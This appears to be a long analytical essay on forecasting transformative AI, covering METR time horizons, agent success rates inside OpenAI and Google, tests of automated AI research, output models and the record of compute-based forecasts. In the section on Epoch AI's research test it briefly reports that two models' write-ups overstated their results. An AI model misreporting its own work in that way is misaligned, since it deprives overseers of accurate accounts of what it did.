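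Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently been rising by 14 points a year. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, found a rise of 16.4 points a year among its models since August 2025. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, finds that among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five points. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4, close to METR's latest figure.

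The two measures therefore agree fairly well on the pace, but they share a weakness. According to Infobae, METR warned in its study of Anthropic that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Also, no score on the index marks the point at which AI becomes transformative.

### Tasks that a program can score

METR needs tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, but most work is messier. METR's researchers rated the messiness of their longer tasks from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even within this narrow range, and they also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running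 automatic tests on it.

Companies concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be verified, which is likely to raise scores on those tasks faster than ability at everything else. METR's November update includes some work that needs judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

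AI has also progressed in fields other than software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including mathematics, self-driving and visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If AI's horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, it reaches software's current level after 6.6 doublings. That takes two years if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and almost four years if each takes seven.

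### How long is long enough?

No one has established how long a horizon AI would need to automate a whole occupation. Few jobs contain single tasks that take a year, but many depend on knowledge that a person builds up over years. The AI Futures Project considered target horizons from 3 to 125 years for an Automated Coder before it turned to other measures. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

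| Target for the 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year | Mid 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 125 working years | Mid 2030 | Early 2034 |

The forecast date varies by almost seven years depending on the target and the doubling time, and of these two METR can measure only the doubling time.

The 50% success rate is another weak point. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that generative AI's central problem is reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. If the curve for Opus 4.5 kept its shape at higher success rates, the model's horizon would be about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. These figures are far outside the range METR can measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin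 the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

How much reliability matters depends on the work. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observes that users need it most when they can't easily check the result or when failure would do serious harm. It matters more for steering a ship than for writing code, because programmers can test their code and undo mistakes. Failures are also partly predictable. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which tasks the model always completes could rely on it for those, but retrying wouldn't help with the tasks it always fails.

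### Evidence from work inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam argued that new data on how AI companies use their own models contradict the famous graphs. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The Epoch Capabilities Index implies task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the AI Futures Project's original 2025 scenario implies lengths more than 100 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection, so the gap is widening.

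OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, supports his figure for the current level. It estimates the share of OpenAI researchers' tasks that agents complete on their own. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from a METR-style curve fitted to them, with task lengths set at the logarithmic midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
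|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The bottom row is a long extrapolation from two points, but it agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon in the row above doubled every five months, which complicates his conclusion about growth. Agents at OpenAI are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time, but only slowly becoming able to do them dependably. Whether real-world progress lags far behind the benchmarks depends on whether a forecaster needs occasional or dependable success.

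Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also fits the view that agents are still far from replacing researchers. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and reports that humans remain involved even though some components are becoming automated.

Part of the gap Naam describes comes from comparing times for people who know the project to different degrees. METR's times are for people who are new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. If the expert is ten times faster, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold, or about seven months' progress at METR's latest rate. More of the gap remains if the expert's advantage is smaller.

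Some of the improvement may also reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI warns. The success rate understates progress if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. There is also no human baseline, and a colleague given the same hurried instructions, with no chance to ask questions, would sometimes fail too.

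Agents can also be very useful without being dependable. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. But much of this value depends on supervision. In September, OpenAI's earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

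Naam's evidence therefore counts less against forecasts of fast progress than against the idea that AI with a one-week horizon can do a week of a researcher's job. Success rates inside AI companies are more relevant to milestones such as the Automated Coder, but forecasters have less than a year of that data.

### Can AI invent better AI?

Some tests measure research ability directly. One uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% gain cost people about $2,500, mostly in working time, though it considers the figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models continue from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained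 about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. By METR's estimate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

Epoch AI set a more demanding test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

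These results seem strange given what AI achieved in mathematics the same year. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about nine decades. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. The same month, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem.

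These systems can now clearly do more than repeat what people have already worked out, but mathematics suits them unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, whereas testing a training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results. A company can also try its models on hundreds of open problems and count any solution as a success, while an automated researcher has to make progress on the problem its employer needs solved. And a famous problem already poses a precise question, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth asking.

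The speedrun and Epoch AI's test also have limits as forecasts. Each covers one or two narrow projects, and the models that found the speedrun improvements are already old by 2026 standards. The results are evidence that AI models had advanced further in mathematics and programming than in open-ended AI research, but they are little help in predicting how long that gap will last.

### From ability to economic output

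Even AI that did most tasks well might not speed up the economy tenfold, because the remaining tasks would hold back the rest. A simple model makes the point. Suppose AI makes a share s of all work k times faster, people move to the work that is left, and more of one kind of work cannot replace another. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / k)

The table sets k at 100 and spreads the gain over ten years.

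| Share of work that AI speeds up | Rise in output | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 7% |
| 80% | 4.8-fold | 17% |
| 90% | 9.2-fold | 25% |
| 95% | 17-fold | 33% |

In this model, AI would have to take over well above 80% of work within a decade to produce the 20 to 30% annual growth that Cotra's definition requires. Making AI a million times faster instead of 100 times hardly changes the second row, because output there can rise at most fivefold. The assumption that one kind of work can't replace another is strict, since customers may buy more of whatever becomes cheap. But software alone cannot build houses or care for patients, so much of the remaining work would have to wait for robots.

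Adoption adds a further delay. In May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control to AI. Companies also have to reorganise their work, decide who is responsible for mistakes and find ways to check what the agents produce.

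AI's effects on economic output so far are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the money goes to imports, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures reflect investment in AI and the wealth it has created, not useful work done by AI. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from that work "debatable and not large". His estimates don't count against a later transformation, which would also begin with small effects, but they show that test scores can rise fast for several years without a transformation.

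### Automating AI research first

The usual reply, which Cotra accepted in 2022, is that AI doesn't have to spread through the economy first, because automating AI research may be enough. Most of the delays just described are shorter inside an AI company, because its staff work on computers, know the tools, and can use a new model before its release. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

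Zvi Mowshowitz takes this argument furthest in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's study of Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. OpenAI's stated goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it has already reached its earlier goal of a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

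But research also has bottlenecks, and the same formula applies to it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and to limit progress. Its agents' success rates in the November report ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. By the time of GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one said Codex had supplied key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

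If that advantage disappears, AI research could speed up a great deal while the rest of the economy still looks much as it does now. Productivity growth would then give forecasters little warning, and they would learn more by tracking which parts of AI research still need people. Even with better AI, factories, power plants and robots would still take time to build. AI may therefore become able to transform the economy soon after AI research is automated, but a forecast of 20% growth also has to allow for construction time.

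## How accurate have forecasts based on compute been?

A forecaster who starts from computing power has to predict how fast inputs such as spending and chips will grow, what AI will be able to do with them, and when it will transform the economy. Since 2020 most forecasters have expected slower growth in inputs and abilities than occurred. Only a few old forecasts gave dates for transformative AI that have already passed, and those dates were too early.

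### Two early forecasts from hardware

Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast for about 2010 was right about the hardware but wrong about the AI he expected to follow. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the much larger amount needed to produce one through training. A machine performing 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain, would need more than 60,000 years to complete GPT-4's training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

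Alexander gives 2023 as the date that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001. Kurzweil's 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A $1,600 graphics card of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁴ standard floating-point operations per second, so his date was too early by his own figure. By Moravec's figure, which is 2,000 times lower, $1,000 had bought a brain's worth of computing power years before 2023. Kurzweil's forecast of AI that matches people is still open, because his long-standing date for it is 2029.

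### Cotra's and Davidson's inputs

In 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's later figures. The numbers in the table are yearly growth factors, and Davidson's come from the settings listed in *Takeoff speeds update*, the early 2025 revision of his model.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Epoch AI's figures |
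|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | 1.9 | Just under 2 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 | Little above 1 | 1.35 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | 1.4 |
| Better methods | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

Alexander gets combined growth of 10.7-fold by multiplying 3.6-fold growth in training compute by a threefold improvement in methods. The figure for spending is 3.6 divided by the gains from cheaper computation and longer training runs. He concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices but greatly underestimated the improvement in methods.

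How accurate Cotra's spending forecast looks depends on which estimates are used. Epoch AI's direct estimates of growth in spending are higher, at 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year, and with fivefold growth in compute the total would be 15-fold instead of 10.7-fold. But Cotra's rate of 1.4 is for the years after 2025. She expected spending to grow much faster before then, reaching $1 billion for the largest run of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February of that year, cost about $400 million. If no one spent more on a run that year, her forecast was two and a half times too high, an error equal to only about a year's growth at the recent rate.

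The error about methods was more serious because it compounds. Over ten years, the difference between 1.3-fold and threefold annual improvement grows to a factor of more than 4,000. Faster improvement brings the forecast date forward by reducing the compute required. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's median requirement was about 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of 11 orders of magnitude.

| Assumed growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Gap closes |
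|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 0.37 | Late 2049 |
| Methods improve 1.7-fold a year, other rates as Cotra assumed | 0.49 | Early 2043 |
| Methods improve threefold a year, other rates as Cotra assumed | 0.74 | 2035 |
| Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, methods as Cotra assumed | 0.67 | Late 2036 |
| Both corrections | 1.03 | About 2031 |

Correcting only the rate for methods moves the date more than 14 years earlier. Correcting training compute appears to move it almost as far, but the table overstates Cotra's error there because it uses, from the start, the slower spending growth she assumed for later years.

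The second row uses the rate that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers. Cotra chose a lower rate, but her forecast would still have been much too late if she had used theirs. Alexander explains that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the image test, while leading language models still had a lot of room to improve.

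A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected social pressure instead. If Cotra had used a higher rate of progress in methods, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her, even though she attributed it mainly to further thought and conversation rather than events. Alexander replied that she had found only one usable study of progress in methods, so she had little freedom to choose that number. The commenter answered that the revision contained about five other changes, each of which brought the date forward, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 without changing that number. Both points are fair, and outsiders cannot tell how much the answer people expected influenced her. She did, however, publish the revision before the release of ChatGPT, which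 changed opinion far more.

An update to Davidson's model moved its forecast from 2040 to 2030. Alexander attributes the change to Epoch AI's measurements, but about half of it comes from the update's guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do.

### The untested requirement

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to Alexander's post, objects that the inputs were easier to estimate than the amount of compute transformative AI needs, which it asserts Cotra got seriously wrong. It compares her method with guessing the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying five rough guesses. If each guess is off by a factor of about two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is off by a factor of about five. But the method fails if even one guess has no connection with reality, and averaging several such estimates doesn't help.

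The comparison explains why good inputs can't make up for a bad estimate of the compute required, but it doesn't establish that Cotra's estimate was bad. Nobody will know whether it was until someone builds transformative AI. So far, events have tested only the bottom of her range. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the 10²⁸ FLOP median of the lifetime anchor, and AI has not transformed the economy. Since Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of her probability, this result provides little evidence about the rest of her range.

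According to the same reply, much of the recent speed-up came from models that reason at length when used, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned a smooth forecast would miss. But compute still matters, and Cotra's choice to measure progress by effective compute has held up better than the numbers she used.

### What the superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. Some of the questions concerned inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's values. The last column gives Epoch AI's growth rates in the same units.

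| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for spending to double | 2 years, lengthening later | 8.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

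The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on methods, although their question was only about image recognition. They did much worse on spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate had passed that by 2023. Their forecast also had the cost doubling every 8.4 years from then on, which would bring it to about $300 million in 2050. OpenAI probably spent more than that on GPT-4.5, about 25 years earlier.

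According to Hadshar, many forecasters had estimated the current cost of training and added a modest multiplier. Some used such old data on chip prices that they unknowingly predicted higher prices than buyers were already paying. Cotra had instead asked how much companies could afford if they expected a large return, and then worked backwards to a training budget. Her approach predicted spending better because companies did come to expect such a return.

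With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. It gives about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs in their 90% range, and a date after 2100 with the most conservative. Most of the delay comes from their expectation that spending will grow more slowly and the price of computation will fall more slowly.

Even this was faster than they believed. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. That question counted AI as transformative if world output in some year exceeded its previous record by 15%. When asked separately about the chance of the same growth by 2100, for any reason, they gave 3%. An event can't be less likely over a longer period, so these answers are probably too rough to rely on heavily.

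### Test scores and mathematics

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the actual results of four AI tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
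| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The forecasters' errors on AI therefore did not come from a general pessimism about new technology.

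Across all the scored questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no good evidence that it beat the program either. These results give some support to extrapolation as a starting point, but less to extrapolating AI trends to 2040, because some of the program's success came on questions about slow-moving quantities over two or three years.

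Forecasts continued to be too low. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Several of these forecasts come from a panel he joined in August 2025.

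| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
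| Solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median was about 28 years too late, even though the question was within their own field. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions whose answers are known and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

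Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. When a model goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test, its score has doubled, even though the change looks negligible. If the doubling continues, the score passes 30% after three more. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. His forecast of a six-hour 80% horizon by the end of 2026, for example, seemed on track in October.

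Not all forecasters underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (88% against an actual 80.9%), and too low for cybersecurity (62% against 82%). The organisers recruited respondents mostly through social media and an AI newsletter, so the respondents probably followed AI more closely than most people in the tournament.

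Their largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. The bolder forecasters expected revenue to triple, which would have produced only $19 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, found in Planned Obsolescence that she had greatly underestimated revenue and somewhat overestimated test scores.

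Company leaders are the main exception to the pattern. According to Todd, they were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to surpass people, with enough numbers for readers to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were later because they thought delays could be very long. The scenario is therefore not a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

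AI Futures Project has graded its own AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from early in the year, found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. The scenario had then been out for 16 and a half months, so events were between two and five months behind it. If that pace continues, something the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

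The two grades also suggest that events moved faster in 2026 than in 2025. If events ran at 65% of the scenario's pace over the first nine months and 80% over the whole period to August, they must have run at almost exactly the scenario's pace from January to August. But the second grading may have used different measures, and the authors were judging their own work both times.

The overall pace also hides large differences between compute and revenue. For late 2025, the scenario includes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as the largest publicly known run. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Unless companies have kept much larger runs secret, ability and revenue stayed near or above the predicted path with less training compute than in the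 scenario.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, also relied heavily on compute to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. It rated three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, the prediction that models anyone can download would become less important.

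### How much the record can prove

The record contains fewer independent tests than it seems. The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000, which would count heavily against the superforecasters. But the rapid improvement of language models produced all four, so the superforecasters' record is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Most of the misses that Todd lists also have a single cause, which is that progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast.

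People also remember forecasts selectively. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* cites this earlier scenario as a success while admitting that it got many things wrong. The scenario was impressive, but to judge how much of its success was luck, readers would need to know how many similar scenarios people wrote in 2021 and how those turned out. Tournaments and surveys are better evidence because the organisers collect everyone's answers before anyone knows who will be right.

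Recent errors toward dates that were too late are a reason to distrust forecasts that have not changed since 2022. Many forecasters have already corrected for these errors, and moving their forecasts earlier again would count the same evidence twice. Forecasts can also be too early, as Moravec's was, when the calculation leaves out a necessary ingredient.

Accuracy about the next year also doesn't show whose long-run forecasts are right. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views of long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected them later. Someone can forecast test scores accurately and still be wrong about what those scores mean for the economy.

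Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by 2026, and these cautious forecasts have been right so far. But people who expect transformative AI in 2030 made the same forecast as people who expect it in 2060, so its accuracy isn't evidence for one date over the other.

No forecast of transformative AI from the 2020s has yet reached its median date, and the first to do so will provide only limited evidence of which models are accurate. Cotra's 2020 model gave an 8% chance by 2030, and Epoch AI's interactive model gives 57%. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, that outcome will favour Cotra's model by only about two to one (92% against 43%). If it has, the outcome will favour Epoch AI's by about seven to one (57% against 8%).

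## How wide should the range of dates be?

A forecaster who is unsure of the premises has to account for that uncertainty when estimating the date. The result is a probability for each year. The following example shows the calculation, using illustrative numbers close to those used earlier.

### From an uncertain gap to a probability for each year

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster thinks effective compute is about five orders of magnitude short of what transformative AI requires. She describes her uncertainty about this gap as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so she is about two thirds sure that the gap is between 3 and 7 orders of magnitude and 95% sure that it is between 1 and 9. She expects effective compute to grow by 1.0 order of magnitude a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.3 a year after that, because money and chips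 run short.

Transformative AI arrives once growth has closed the gap, so

Chance of arrival by a given date = Φ((G − 5) / 2)

G is the growth since the end of 2026, in orders of magnitude, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean. By the end of 2030, G is 4, half a standard deviation below the mean, so the chance is 31%. By the end of 2035, G is 4 + (5 × 0.3), or 5.5, so the chance is 60%.

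| By the end of | Growth since 2026 | Chance if the model is right | Chance with 80% credence in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 7% | 6% |
| 2029 | 3 | 16% | 13% |
| 2030 | 4 | 31% | 25% |
| 2031 | 4.3 | 36% | 30% |
| 2035 | 5.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 2040 | 7 | 84% | 70% |
| 2050 | 10 | 99% | 84% |

In the third column, the most likely single year is 2030, with a 15% chance, but the median is spring 2034 because the slowdown spreads the later probability thinly over many years. *AI 2027* had medians later than its most likely year for a similar reason. The last column, discussed below, also allows for doubt about the model itself.

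The forecaster's 80% range, from her 10th to her 90th percentile, runs from mid 2029 to late 2042. If she had expected no slowdown, the range would have ended in mid 2034, and her probability for 2035 would have been 98% instead of 60%. If she thinks a slowdown has a 50% chance, her probability for 2035 should be the average of the two, 79%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
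|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Mean gap of 4 | 50% | 77% |
| Mean gap of 6 | 16% | 40% |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 16% | 69% |
| Growth of 0.7 a year until 2030 | 14% | 36% |
| No slowdown after 2030 | 31% | 98% |

The row for the standard deviation shows that being more certain about the size of the gap halves the chance of arrival by 2030, because an early date requires the gap to be much smaller than expected. Uncertainty about the compute requirement is therefore a reason to take both early and late dates more seriously.

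### Doubt about the model itself

These figures assume that enough compute brings transformative AI and that growth follows the expected path. Suppose the forecaster gives the model a credence of 80%, meaning that she thinks it has an 80% chance of being right. If it is wrong, she expects a 1% chance of transformative AI each year, from discoveries that have little to do with compute. Over four years that adds up to 3.9%, and over nine years to 8.6%. Her overall probabilities are

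By 2030: 0.8 × 30.9% + 0.2 × 3.9% ≈ 25%

By 2035: 0.8 × 59.9% + 0.2 × 8.6% ≈ 50%

The 80% is a judgement, like the other inputs. If we instead used 40%, the chance that an earlier example gave to all four premises holding, the results would be 15% and 29%.

Doubt about the model affects the latest dates most. It moves the forecaster's 10th percentile by only a couple of months, but it moves her 90th percentile from 2042 to about 2095. If the model is wrong, she has almost no idea when to expect transformative AI, and a 20% chance of that is enough to account for the whole upper end of the range.

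The outputs of published models usually don't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong, so readers have to adjust for it themselves. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, with its original settings, gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Anyone who quotes such an output as a forecast is implicitly treating the model as certain to be right.

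### A starting point that ignores compute

The 1% a year needs some justification too. Tom Davidson proposed a way to choose such a number in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on semi-informative priors. A prior is the probability someone starts from before considering particular evidence. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not yet succeeded.

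In his simplest version, each year is a trial. If f is the probability of success that seemed reasonable for the first year, and n years have since passed without success, then

Chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Every failure lowers the estimate a little. Davidson preferred an f of 1/300, which he chose partly by looking at how long other ambitious research goals had taken. After 70 years of failure, that gives a chance of 1/370, or 0.27%, for 2027. Laplace's rule, which is meant for someone who knows nothing about the problem, sets f at 1/2 and gives 1/72, or 1.4%. The forecaster's 1% corresponds to an f of 1/30, which puts her estimate between Davidson's and Laplace's.

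Davidson also tried versions in which a trial was a 1% increase in research effort or in compute. These versions gave higher probabilities because research effort and compute had both been growing quickly. Averaging over many versions, he estimated about an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

The calendar version is useful because it doesn't depend on a scaling law or a comparison with the brain. But it ignores how AI has changed between 1976 and 2026. Even if the compute model is wrong, AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians could not, and someone who knows this should probably expect more than 1% a year. Raising the figure to 3% adds at most about three percentage points to the forecaster's probabilities for 2030 and 2035, but it moves her 90th percentile from 2095 to about 2051. Two people can therefore nearly agree about the next decade while their 90th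 percentiles differ by more than 40 years, for reasons that neither could easily test.

### What it would mean if nothing happened

If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, that will be only weak evidence against the compute model, because non-arrival by then is likely even if the model is right. The forecaster now gives the model an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. The chance of non-arrival is 69% if the model is right and 96% if it is wrong. Non-arrival would therefore multiply her odds by 69/96, to about 2.9 to 1, and lower her credence from 80% to 74%.

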